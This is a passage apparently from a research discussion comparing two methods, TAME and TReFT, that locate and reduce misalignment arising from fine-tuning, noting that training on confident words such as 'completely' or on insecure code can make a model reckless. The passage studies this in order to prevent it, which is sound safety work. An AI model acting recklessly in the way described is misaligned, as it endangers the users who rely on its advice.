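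TAME locates misalignment in confident words in the answer, and TReFT locates it in the template. These findings are compatible because the tokens that teach a behaviour need not be the ones whose processing produces it when the model is in use. For example, training on the word "completely" can change the keys and values of the line break after "assistant", and those can make the model reckless when a bored user asks for something to do. TAME removes the source of the change by masking the word, and TReFT restricts one of the places where the change can end up. TAME's success is therefore not evidence that misalignment arises in decoding.

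TAME acts during training, so it could also prevent a behaviour that would otherwise end up in the decoding weights, and it doesn't depend on which prompt tokens would have carried the behaviour. It can fail if the remaining 60% of tokens also teach the behaviour, and a higher learning rate or longer training would give those tokens more influence. Insecure code may be a harder case than medical advice, since code contains few words that express confidence. The method also needs a model that has already learned the behaviour, because it scores tokens by comparing that model with the original. The scores don't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, so in a dataset that teaches a wanted skill along with an unwanted habit, the highest-scoring tokens could include the ones that teach the skill.
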